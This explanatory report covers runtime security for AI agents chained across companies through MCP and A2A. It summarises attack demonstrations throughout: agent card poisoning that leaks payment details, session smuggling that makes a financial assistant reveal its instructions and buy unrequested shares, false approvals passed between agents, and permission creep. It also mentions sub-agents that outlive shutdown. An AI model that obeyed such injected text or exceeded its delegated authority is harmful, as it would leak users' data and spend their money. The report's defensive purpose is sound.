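# Runtime security for AI agents that call other agents and outside services

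## How agents from different companies come to work in one chain

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by searching a database, sending an email or placing an order. Some agents also hand parts of their work to other agents, including ones that belong to other companies. Runtime security protects these agents while they work by checking what each one receives, does and passes on, and stopping it when something goes wrong. It borrows much from older computer security, especially access control, the rules about who may do what. Those rules need additions because a language model, rather than a programmer, decides the next step.

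An agent's operator is the company or person that runs it and is responsible for it. An agent delegates when it gives part of its task, and some of its authority, to another agent. All the agents and services that take part in one task form a chain, and each handover from a caller to the agent or service it calls is a hop.

### How an agent uses a tool

A language model by itself only produces text. It can list the steps for arranging a meeting, but the user has to open the calendar and send the email (Granados, 2026). *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a paper on access control for agents, describes how a model with tools can act. The model writes a structured request that names an operation and its parameters. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model reads before each step. The model then proposes another action, and the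 loop continues without a sequence written in advance.

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data. The MCP team reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP connects a host, the application that contains the agent, to servers, which are programs that offer tools. A server may run on the same computer as the host or on a remote one.

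Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather lookup as its worked example. The host's client software requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain English, and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The model picks the weather tool, the client sends a call with "New York" as the location, and the server returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions, which goes into the model's context. Since the July 2026 version, each request is self-contained, so a server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send back with the next call.

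The model makes these choices based on its interpretation of the context. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call. Its rules on access to information are stricter. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host holds the full conversation and controls what passes between servers, while each server receives only the information it needs. An operator can therefore check in one place which tools an agent called and with what inputs.

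### How an agent finds and calls another agent

Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 as a standard way for agents from different makers to find and talk to one another. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) dates the final text of version 1.0 to March 2026 and counts more than 150 supporting organisations. A2A connects agents to other agents, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools. A tool takes defined inputs and often finishes in one exchange, whereas an agent plans, asks questions back and may work for hours. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a repair shop, where a mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and A2A to ask an outside supplier's agent whether it has a part in stock.

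The caller begins with the other agent's card, a file that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. The card is normally at a fixed address on the operator's website. Ghumare notes that there is no standard registry of cards, and that the entries for skills consist only of names, descriptions, tags and examples. The model often has to judge which agent suits the job. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, describes a Google sample program that fetches the card of every agent on its list, pastes the descriptions into its model's instructions and lets the model choose. The instructions therefore include text from outside operators before any work has begun, which an attacker could exploit.

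A2A has no separate step for opening a session. The caller sends a first message with its credentials, and the called agent either answers at once or creates a task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the task its own ID and a context ID. The session consists only of this shared context ID, which marks later messages as part of the same conversation.

The task then moves through a few states. It may be working, or paused because it needs more input or an authorisation, in which case the caller sends another message. The caller can check the state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address for notifications. A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it succeeds, the caller receives the product, which A2A calls an artifact, such as a document, an image or a set of figures.

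A2A treats agents as opaque, so the caller cannot see the called agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The called agent could use a dozen MCP tools or call three more agents while the caller sees only the status "working".

### A purchase across four companies

Suppose a manufacturer needs 400 replacement valves. Its purchasing agent has permission to read the firm's contracts and to place orders of up to €50,000. It sends the request to a broker's sourcing agent. The sourcing agent works out that it needs a price and a delivery date, so it calls a supplier's quoting agent and a freight company's agent. The sourcing agent combines their answers into one offer, and the purchasing agent decides whether to order. The chain has four agents, four operators and three hops.

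The manufacturer could have used a central orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, calls every specialist and gathers the results. Fu and colleagues describe a travel planner of this kind. The orchestrator takes a request for a trip to France, gets free dates from a calendar agent and the forecast for those dates from a weather agent, books through hotel and flight agents, and assembles the itinerary. Each specialist's answer returns to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator's operator can log and check the answers there.

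In the purchasing chain, each agent delegates to the next. The sourcing agent decides which supplier to ask, how much of the manufacturer's request to repeat, and what to leave out of the reply. The manufacturer chose the broker but not the supplier. In the agent networks that the software company MuleSoft documents, each broker also issues its own task and context IDs, and the original client never sees the second broker's IDs. If the valves turned out wrong, the manufacturer would not have the ID that the supplier's agent used for the job.

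Real systems mix the two designs, and using an orchestrator does not guarantee a view of the whole chain. The hotel agent in the travel example may also delegate work, and the orchestrator would have no more information about that than the manufacturer has about the supplier.

### Why this differs from ordinary software integration

Companies have connected their ordering systems to those of other companies for decades. In these conventional systems, engineers on both sides agree on the calls, the code fixes their order, and every field has one meaning. A program that expects a price accepts a number and rejects anything else. With agents, the sequence of calls is determined while the task runs. Muruaga points out that it depends on how the model interprets its context, which includes retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. The wording of a price quote can therefore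 affect which agent is called next.

The path also has no single set of rules. The A2A specification leaves each agent to define its own authorisation model, and Ghumare adds that each layer a request crosses has separate instrumentation. The broker, for example, sets its own rules on who may see a contract price and controls its own logs.

The most important difference for security is that the model receives the user's request, the agent card and the supplier's quote as text in one context, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. If the supplier's quote includes a note asking the buyer to state its current contract price "for comparison", a conventional program stores the note, but an agent may look up the price and send it. Schemas help somewhat. MCP lets a server declare a schema for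 its results and recommends that clients check the results against it. But a schema can only establish that the delivery date is a date and the note is a string, and quotes between companies tend to include notes.

The note in the quote has no authority of its own, but the purchasing agent does, so the agent could become a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for their own ends. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example from software development. A coding assistant's powerful credential for a code-hosting site leaks to a lesser agent during a handover. An attacker can then get that agent to make a private code repository public just by sending it a well-made request.

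Leaks of this kind do so much damage because many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Even the shopping-basket identifier in MCP becomes a bearer token if the server does not check who is calling. Ghumare warns that every agent in a chain can read credentials sent inside messages, and recommends using a separate channel for credentials.

One old remedy is the reference monitor, a component outside the model that must approve every action before it happens. Muruaga, who calls it a "policy enforcement point", argues that a rule in the model's instructions is no substitute, because the model can ignore it or an attacker's text can override it. The ordering system can enforce the €50,000 limit regardless of what the model has read, while the same limit in the purchasing agent's instructions holds only as long as the model follows it. But the ordering system's check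 would still allow an order for €49,000 of overpriced valves. Muruaga accepts this limitation in the paper's own design, which restricts the authority an agent can exercise but does not judge whether a permitted action is the right one.

### What checks at runtime add

Before deployment, the manufacturer should test its agent against hostile documents, vet the broker and trim the agent's permissions, since an attacker cannot use a permission the agent never had. But these checks cover only the system as it was when tested. An MCP server may change its list of tools while it is in use. In the early version of A2A that Fu and colleagues examined, a client could detect a changed agent card only by fetching the card again. They also warn of agents that behave well until a customer has integrated them, then turn malicious. The manufacturer also cannot test the supplier's agent in advance, because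 the broker's agent picks the supplier after the task has started.

It is just as hard to decide in advance which combinations of actions to allow. The purchasing agent has good reason to read contracts and to write to the broker. Muruaga observes that conventional access control judges each request on its own. It would therefore allow both actions, even when the message contains what the agent has just read in a contract. Only a check that runs during the task and keeps a record of earlier actions can block the message because the agent has read the contract.

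Runtime checks test whether the agent receiving a particular call is the one the caller meant to reach, whether the credential covers the requested action, and whether the document being sent should leave the company. At runtime, someone can still intervene by refusing a call, withdrawing a credential or cancelling a task, but they have less control when the task is running at another company. The manufacturer can ask the broker's agent to cancel, but the A2A specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed, and the supplier may already be packing valves.

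### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of common software weaknesses, published a list for agents in December 2025. In Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the entries run from ASI01 to ASI10:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
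6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

Most of these can befall an agent that works alone. Identity and privilege abuse, insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures concern chains most directly.

Identity and privilege abuse covers agents that end up with more authority than anyone intended, through stored credentials, inherited roles or careless delegation. If the purchasing agent forwarded its ordering credential along with the request for valves, the broker's agent could place orders in the manufacturer's name.

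Insecure inter-agent communication means that agents exchange messages without encryption, without proof of the sender, or without checking that the content makes sense. An attacker can then alter a quote on its way to the broker, resend an old one, or pose as the freight agent.

A cascading failure is a fault in one agent that causes faults in the agents that depend on it, and it can happen without an attacker. Sotiropoulos describes a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. The defence agents downstream treat the alert as fact and shut down systems that were not under threat. In the purchasing chain, a quoting agent that confuses single valves with boxes of ten could leave the manufacturer with 4,000 valves.

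The list reflects the judgement of hundreds of contributors and reviewers and does not measure how often each risk occurs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but their launch statement cites a named incident for only six of them. It cites none for the three that matter most for chains.

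## How one agent can misdirect the agents that call it

In the valve purchase, authority passes from the manufacturer's agent to the broker's agent and then to the supplier's. But text passes in both directions, and a called agent can use what it sends back to steer its caller. The called agent's operator may have built it to do this, or an attacker may have broken into an honest company's server. Either way, the called agent can influence the caller when the caller chooses an agent, while they exchange messages, and when the caller acts on the result.

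### When the caller chooses an agent

The broker's agent finds a supplier by reading agent cards. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in a version 1.0 card. Ten hold addresses, version numbers and other settings that ordinary software can check. The other four, which are the name, description, skills and provider's details, contain free text that the supplier writes for a model to read. The caller's software often pastes this text into the prompt it gives its model, as the Google sample program does. Prompt injection through this text is called agent card poisoning.

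Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, demonstrates the problem with a simulated hotel booking. Before receiving any customer requests, the calling agent collected and stored the cards of outside agents, including one whose description contained an attacker's instructions. A user then requested a hotel, giving a name, destination, dates and payment card details. The calling agent's software built a prompt from this request, all the stored cards and a list of tools, one of which could send data to outside web addresses. The model produced a plan to send the whole booking, including the payment details, to the attacker's address and then delegate the booking to the hotel agent as usual. Both steps used approved tools in a valid way.

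Because the prompt contained every stored card, a hostile agent may be able to influence the calling agent without being selected for the job. A supplier that the broker would never pick could still affect what the broker's agent does with an order.

LevelBlue's earlier demonstration, *Agent In the Middle*, showed how an agent can be chosen for a task that another agent suits better. A tester from the company's SpiderLabs team set up four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated text, one gave the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth agent's card described it as good at everything and included a request for priority. When the tester asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the model's reasoning identified the currency agent as a direct fit, but the model chose the fourth agent. According to the title, such a card wins "all the tasks", but the article shows only this one question.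 The tester adds that the chosen agent could return a slightly wrong exchange rate, which the user or another program might then act on.

Both demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but neither gives a success rate. They also depend on the set-up. Keysight's calling agent could leak the booking in this way only because it had a general-purpose tool for sending data. Both companies also have a commercial interest. Keysight uses the attack to promote CyPerf, its product for testing network defences, and LevelBlue sells security services.

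Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested whether the wording of an agent's card can affect which agent a model chooses. They gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 requests to book flights, along with cards for near-identical agents. The altered cards contained no instructions to the model. The models chose an agent with a normal name over one with a name padded to three times that length 97% of the time. When one card repeated its description three times, they chose it in 90% of cases. They chose a positive description over a negative one about 98% of the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. Still, a supplier could gain an advantage this way without writing anything that a filter would recognise as an attack.

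An agent can also win a job by imitating another agent. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find one genuine agent card mixed in with ten close copies. Averaged over several models, they failed in about 82% of trials, only a little better than the 91% expected from random guessing. This is hardly surprising, since a good copy may differ from the original only in an identifier or a web address, and the text does not show which came first.

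It is less clear how often anyone does this in practice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid cards. Two reviewers labelled 27 of these suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a line saying the agent should be the top recommendation for such tools. The reviewers judged only the text, so they would have labelled a hostile agent benign if its card was modest and well written.

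### During the conversation

Suppose the broker's agent has picked a supplier whose card looks fine. The supplier's quoting agent may legitimately pause the task to ask for details, such as what pressure the valves must withstand. If the agent is hostile, it can use such pauses to manipulate its caller over several turns.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at security vendor Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it called "agent session smuggling". After the caller asks its question, the called agent sends requests of its own before delivering the expected answer. The attack depends on both agents remembering the session, so that later messages can build on earlier ones and no single message has to contain the whole attack. The hostile agent also runs on a model, so it can adapt each message to the caller's last reply, unlike a poisoned document, whose text is fixed.

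Unit 42 tested this with a financial assistant that called a malicious research assistant. In the first test, a user looked up an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The research assistant then delivered the news.

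In the second test, the research assistant presented its extra requests as processing requirements. The financial assistant responded by buying ten shares the user had never asked for. This test assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, the kind of information the first test extracted.

The testers could see all of this because their developer interface displayed every internal action. A customer with an ordinary chat window would probably have seen only a request for news and a news summary. The customer would have discovered the purchase later, if they checked the account.

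According to Unit 42, the weakness was in the financial assistant, which did what its partner asked, and not in the A2A protocol. Unit 42 says the protocol carried the messages as designed, and that any protocol with remembered, multi-turn sessions would have the same problem. That seems right, but A2A exists to connect agents from different companies, where trusting another agent's requests is hardest to justify. Unit 42 rates the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. It had not seen the attack outside its own tests, and two successful demonstrations do not show how often the attack would work.

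*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) simulated conversations between a user's assistant and an outside service agent in travel, real estate and insurance, using 864 attacks and seven models from 2025. Each request for private information came with a plausible reason. For example, an estate agent's program needs to know that a buyer wants a guest room, but it might also ask who visits and how often so that it can suggest the right layout. A careful assistant would confirm that the buyer wants a guest room without sharing details about the visitors.

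Depending on the model, the attacks on privacy succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases. Attempts to make the assistant do something harmful, such as cancelling an appointment or choosing an overpriced option, succeeded in 2% to 60%. Models that did the task better also tended to leak more private information. One plausible explanation is that a good answer to a supplier's question often draws on the same facts as an indiscreet one.

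The valve supplier needs the quantity and the delivery address. It might also ask how many valves the manufacturer has left, supposedly to schedule the delivery. The answer could show how urgently the manufacturer has to buy. If the broker's agent does not know the answer, it may pass the question to the purchasing agent, which then receives it from a broker the manufacturer trusts.

### When the caller acts on the result

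The finished offer also arrives under the broker's name, although parts of it come from a supplier that the manufacturer did not choose. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) gives reasons why this makes errors and manipulation harder to notice. An agent may trust a message from another agent more than the same message from an outside source. Each agent also sees only part of the task and summarises what it received before passing it on. For example, the supplier's quote might say that the price applies only to brass valves. If the broker's summary includes the price but omits that restriction, the purchasing agent has nothing to check the summary against.

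An attacker can exploit that trust deliberately. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, calls one form of this attack "inter-agent trust escalation". A compromised agent claims a false identity or more permissions than it has, and the coordinating agent accepts the claim without checking it. For example, the broker might falsely reply that the manufacturer's finance department has already approved the offer. If the purchasing agent takes this as an approval, it becomes a confused deputy and places a real order with its own valid credential.

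The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy, from April 2025, relied largely on interviews and threat modelling. Version 2.0 adds seven types of failure and draws on a year of tests on deployed agents by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. In several of these tests, one outside input set off a chain of actions that ended in serious harm, such as stolen data or access to further systems. Nobody had to do anything after starting the agent. In the purchasing example, the input could be a single price quote.

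The red team also found that individually harmless steps can add up to harm. Suppose the supplier's agent proposes 450 valves instead of 400 to reach a discount, then a substitute model that is in stock, then express freight because the substitute ships from abroad. A purchasing agent might reasonably accept each change, and the manufacturer would end up paying far more for valves it did not want. In a related failure, session context contamination, an attacker plants information early in a session to bias later decisions without triggering a safeguard at any step. According to Microsoft, detecting either pattern requires analysis of the whole session, which most of the systems it tested lacked. Human approval often failed as well.

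Many of the most damaging attacks began with the testers learning how the system worked, often just by asking it. Similarly, in Unit 42's experiments, the attacker learned about the financial assistant's tools before the share purchase. Microsoft, which sells security products, gives no success rates and does not name the systems, so its findings show which attacks worked on deployed agents but not how common the weaknesses are.

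A result can also harm the user more directly. Li and colleagues had a hostile agent return documents with an embedded script, a small program that a web browser might run when displaying the document. The coordinating agent passed the documents on in every trial. With Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter, 91% to 94% still got through. The test counted an attack as successful once the document reached the user's side, so these figures do not measure how many scripts a browser would have run.

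### Signed cards

A digital signature lets the caller check that nobody has changed a card since its publisher signed it. In A2A 1.0, according to Ghumare, the publisher puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same sequence of characters, and signs it with a private key. The caller puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has replaced the web address in the card, the check fails. AG2's *card signing*, a page of documentation for an agent framework, adds that the signature travels with the card, so it still works after a registry has stored the card and passed it on, whereas an encrypted connection authenticates only the connection itself.

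This would stop many of the imitations in Li and colleagues' test, provided the caller already knew which key belonged to the real company. It would not have stopped Keysight's attack, because a hostile operator can validly sign its own poisoned card. Ghumare likewise says the caller has to verify the signature, then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Signatures are also optional in A2A. In the purchasing chain, the broker would check the supplier's card, and the manufacturer would have to rely on the broker having done so.

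Microsoft proposes extending the principle from cards to messages. In high-risk systems, every message between agents would carry proof of who sent it, and a coordinating agent would not grant extra permissions based on a role another agent claims. The false approval from the finance department would then fail. But a genuine agent that an attacker has taken over can still prove its identity, so limits on delegated authority matter here too.

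### Treating remote text as data

Operators can also try to make the model treat outside text as information and never as instructions. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose screening cards before the calling agent sees them. Simple rules check for warning signs such as invisible characters, and a separate model judges the card's meaning. The separate model has no tools or memory, so deceiving it does not by itself give a card control of the calling agent.

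With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the screening caught 97% of 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of 60 untouched ones. The small open model Mistral Nemo caught only 34% of the same attacks. The 310 real cards were harder to screen, partly because advertising and manipulation overlap. GPT-5.5 found 25 of the 28 that two human reviewers distrusted, but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 found all 28 but flagged nearly half of the harmless cards, which would shut out many honest suppliers. The reviewers themselves initially disagreed on ten cards, always over whether a card was harmless or suspicious.

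Another approach is to tell the calling model how to handle outside text. Qiao and colleagues tried this with a web page that contained hidden instructions. When they only warned the agent to expect attacks, 64% of the attacks still succeeded. When they told it what to avoid and exactly how to respond, 4% or less did. But the effect can vary greatly between models. Malla and Siby tested an attack in which web content leads agents to pass a task among themselves in a loop. Stronger instructions cut its success rate from 100% to 8% for one model and made only a modest difference for others. An operator that changes its model would therefore have to repeat the tests.

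Unit 42 suggests context grounding for conversations. The calling agent's software records the purpose of the user's request, compares each incoming message with it, and ends the session if the conversation drifts too far. This would probably catch an instruction to buy shares during a request for news. It would do much less against the questions in ConVerse, which stay on topic, or against a supplier's agent that asks about stock levels while discussing a delivery.

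### Confirmation through a separate channel

Unit 42 considers human confirmation the most effective defence for sensitive actions, as long as the model cannot influence how the question reaches the person. When an agent is about to place an order, the software around it would pause the task and show a prompt in a fixed part of the application, or send a notification to the buyer's phone. Microsoft adds that the prompt should describe the actual tool call, not the agent's account of it. It also recommends splitting combined actions into their parts and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo. With such a prompt, the user in Unit 42's second test, who had asked for the news, would have seen a request to buy ten shares.

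The check applies only to actions that someone has marked as sensitive. In the first test the damage came from answers to ordinary questions, and few operators would want to approve every reply their agent sends. The manufacturer's prompt also covers only the last decision in the chain. Its buyer would see the supplier, the quantity and the price, but not that a poisoned card had led the broker's agent to pass over a cheaper supplier.

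## How permissions build up across hops and over time

A deceived agent can do only what its permissions allow, so the harm from a poisoned card or a hostile quote depends on how much authority the agent holds when it reads the text. Agents often have more permissions than their present task needs, and the growth of permissions beyond that need is called permission creep. It happens across hops when a caller passes its whole credential to the next agent, and over time when an operator grants a permission for one task and nobody withdraws it.

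### Reach as a set

An agent's reach is everything it could read, change or trigger if an attacker took control of it. Reach can be treated as a set of pairs of an operation and a resource, such as reading a contract or deleting a file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" this way and includes what the agent can do indirectly, through a credential or a tool server. An agent with one harmless-looking tool may have a wide reach if the tool's own login gives access to a whole database.

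One example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. But if the user logged in with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them on every repository the user can access. For a user with 50 repositories, that is about 2,000 tool-repository pairs, when the task needs only two.

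### When a credential travels down the chain

In the valve purchase, the purchasing agent can read contracts, place orders of up to €50,000 and write to the broker. The freight agent needs only the weight of the goods and the delivery address. Suppose the purchasing agent attaches its bearer token to the request and the broker's agent forwards everything. Writing R for reach, the freight agent now has:

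R(freight agent) = its own permissions ∪ R(purchasing agent)

The freight agent can do everything the purchasing agent can, including placing orders in the manufacturer's name. The broker's agent holds the same token, and so does the supplier's agent if the broker forwarded it there. Anyone who breaks into a company that holds the token can use it the same way, so the manufacturer's contracts are only as safe as the least secure of up to four companies.

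To prevent this, each agent's delegated access has to be a subset of its caller's. Muruaga proves that this holds in a design where permissions can only narrow at each hop and the whole chain shares one damage budget. Every resource has a score between 0 and 1, and an agent can access a resource only if that score is within the remaining budget. An attacker who takes over an agent several hops down is therefore limited to the permissions and budget left at that point. The proof requires every agent in the chain to use the same scores, which would be hard for four companies with separate systems to arrange. Attenuated credentials, which a holder can narrow but not widen, need less coordination.

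### When grants outlive their task

Suppose the purchasing agent receives three new grants a week for its tasks, such as access to another supplier's folder. If none expires, the agent holds 3 × 52 = 156 grants after a year. If each expires after seven days, it holds about three at any time. The number levels off at the rate of new grants multiplied by their lifetime, so with a 30-day expiry the agent would hold about 13. If it received half as many new grants but none expired, it would still hold 78 after a year.

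Granting each permission only when the agent needs it does not solve the problem either. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, with a different permission needed for each step. If the agent holds all three throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at each step, or six in total. If it receives each one when needed but keeps it, it has zero unnecessary permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, or three in total. This avoids the three permissions granted too early, but not the three left over from finished steps. Reaching zero also requires withdrawing each permission after its step.

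Yu and colleagues also ran one small test with a model, Qwen2 7B, which is old and small. In an email task, a delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider, and the model tried to do so in all 12 runs. The message went out in the nine runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where it had expired. The expiry was ideal, however, because the researchers had specified in advance what each step needed, which the operator of a general-purpose agent rarely knows.

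*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents in actual use and found that four store a user's approval as a rule they can reuse in later tasks. The researchers had agents build up approvals through harmless tasks, then measured what share of new actions that would normally need approval ran without it being requested. Goose stores only the name of the approved tool, and after one task it ran all the new actions without asking. Gemini CLI, which stores the first part of a command, let through 12% after one task and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode match commands more closely and let through only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

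Zhang and colleagues then measured how much this helps an attacker, using 508 prompt-injection cases, six models and simulated approval rules. With no stored approvals, every attack stopped at a request for permission. After 64 harmless tasks, with approvals stored by tool name, up to 35% succeeded, depending on the model. The increase came from the software around the models no longer requesting permission, not from the models attempting more harmful actions. The success rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 5, which attempted a harmful action in only one case.

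Limiting each approval to one exact resource reduced attack success rates from 11–35% to 1–4% among the four models that the attacks affected most. Some attacks still worked because the effect of an approved action can change. For example, a user may approve running a script that someone later alters. Tying approvals to the current task reduced attack success to zero, but the user then had to approve the same action again for each new task.

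People tire of repeated permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them. If an operator replaces lasting grants with constant prompts, users may approve them out of habit, and the prompts would then add little protection.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, reports many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them during use or letting them expire. Even stopping an agent may not end the permissions it granted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running after an operator shuts down the agent that started them.

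### Shared service accounts

An agent can also extend what its users can do. An operator may give the agent a service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person, and let many employees use the agent. Suppose a warehouse trainee at the manufacturer may not open supplier contracts. The trainee asks the purchasing agent what the firm pays for valves. The agent looks up the price with its own account, which has access, and answers. In effect, the trainee's reach has become:

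R(trainee) ∪ R(purchasing agent)

This can happen without an attacker or prompt injection. Reviewing the trainee's own account would not reveal the problem, because nobody changed that account. To close the gap, the software has to allow only actions that both the trainee and the agent are permitted to carry out. That requires identifying who made each request, which the contract system cannot do from a shared account.

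Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) gives one reason operators overlook how permissions build up. Many access rules were never written into software because companies relied on employees to notice when a request looked wrong. The article discusses a support assistant at Meta that carried out permitted operations for whoever was talking to it. A human support worker might have refused a stranger's request to change the recovery email address on a celebrity's account.

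### How many permissions go unused

The most widely quoted recent figure is that workers use 4% of their permissions. It comes from the *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, which the access-control company Oso wrote with the data-security company Cyera. They analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers over 90 days. The report presents the figure as a warning about agents, which often inherit an employee's access, but the figure measures how people use business software.

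Much of the unused access behind the 4% figure belongs to people who never opened the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. The 17% is probably a better guide to what an agent would inherit from someone who actually does the job. It may still overstate use, because Oso counts a permission to read sales records as fully used once a worker has read one of them. Both companies sell products for managing access, and the data come from organisations that already buy such tools.

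Older studies support this. Parkinson and colleagues trace a figure of 1% to a 2023 Microsoft report on cloud permissions. They also cite a 2022 study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. Those workflows are programs, so they resemble agents more closely than office workers do. The closest evidence Parkinson and colleagues cite on agents themselves is a test of tool choice with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

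### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software kit that connects the model to its tools. In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi examined what these frameworks do to limit an agent's authority. They assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it.

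They consider four threats. An attacker may turn an agent into a confused deputy, steal a token and reuse it elsewhere, use prompt injection to make an agent seek or use permissions outside its task, or take over a sub-agent that has more authority than its job requires. From these they derive eight requirements:

1. Every agent's authority can be traced cryptographically to a grant by a person.
2. Each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it.
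3. A credential works only for the program that received it.
4. Credentials last only a short time.
5. Keys and secrets change automatically.
6. A revocation quickly reaches every point that checks permissions.
7. A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation chain.
8. Software outside the model decides what the agent may do.

The last requirement matters most to the authors, because a hijacked model that controls access will grant access. It amounts to a reference monitor.

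| System | How the authors examined it | Protection against the four threats | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | Partial for stolen tokens only | One fully, five partly |

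MCP did better because its rules tie each token to one named server, so a stolen token does not work on another. MCP fully meets the requirement for short-lived credentials, but it does not narrow authority from one agent to the next. Some of these ratings depend on judgement. The paper also rates MCP in a comparison of standards, and the two ratings differ on key rotation, revocation and logging. Deployed MCP servers may also fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live remote servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication.

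Of the three frameworks, Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a fixed script in place of a model. The script was reasonable because they were testing whether the framework would stop a bad call, not how often a model would make one. The results also describe the frameworks' defaults. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, and a careful developer can add the missing checks.

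Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), after auditing the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its specific values, is allowed. For example, a refund tool may require a properly formatted account number, but an attacker's account number would pass that check too.

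In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that changed the payout account to one the attacker had chosen. Mellafe Zuvic's own open-source checker, ScopeGate, compared the same call with an approved list and refused it. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could learn from each refusal, while allowing all ten legitimate test calls. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", so even a simple limit needs careful testing. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote service, which may have further checks.

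The two studies overlap only on LangGraph, and in both, the researchers recommend a remedy they built themselves. It is still fairly easy to confirm that the checks are missing, because the code is public. Mellafe Zuvic examined single calls, whereas Dantuluri and Sundi looked at delegation. A chain needs both kinds of check, since a list of approved accounts does not show whether the calling agent received its authority properly.

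### Reach with and without a broker

Dantuluri and Sundi also built an authorisation broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the receiving agent. It then checks every tool call against that token and records the chain.

The paper compares the broker with its authors' own basic system, in which agents passed around one broad bearer token and the model decided what was allowed. All four threats succeeded against the basic system and none against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to, so the protection depends on reliable proof of each agent's identity. A check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less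 time than a model needs to answer.

In a simulation of 2,000 delegations, the synthetic environment had 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. A compromised sub-agent that had been passed a bearer token could reach all 8,100 every time. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5, exactly those covered by the subtask it had received.

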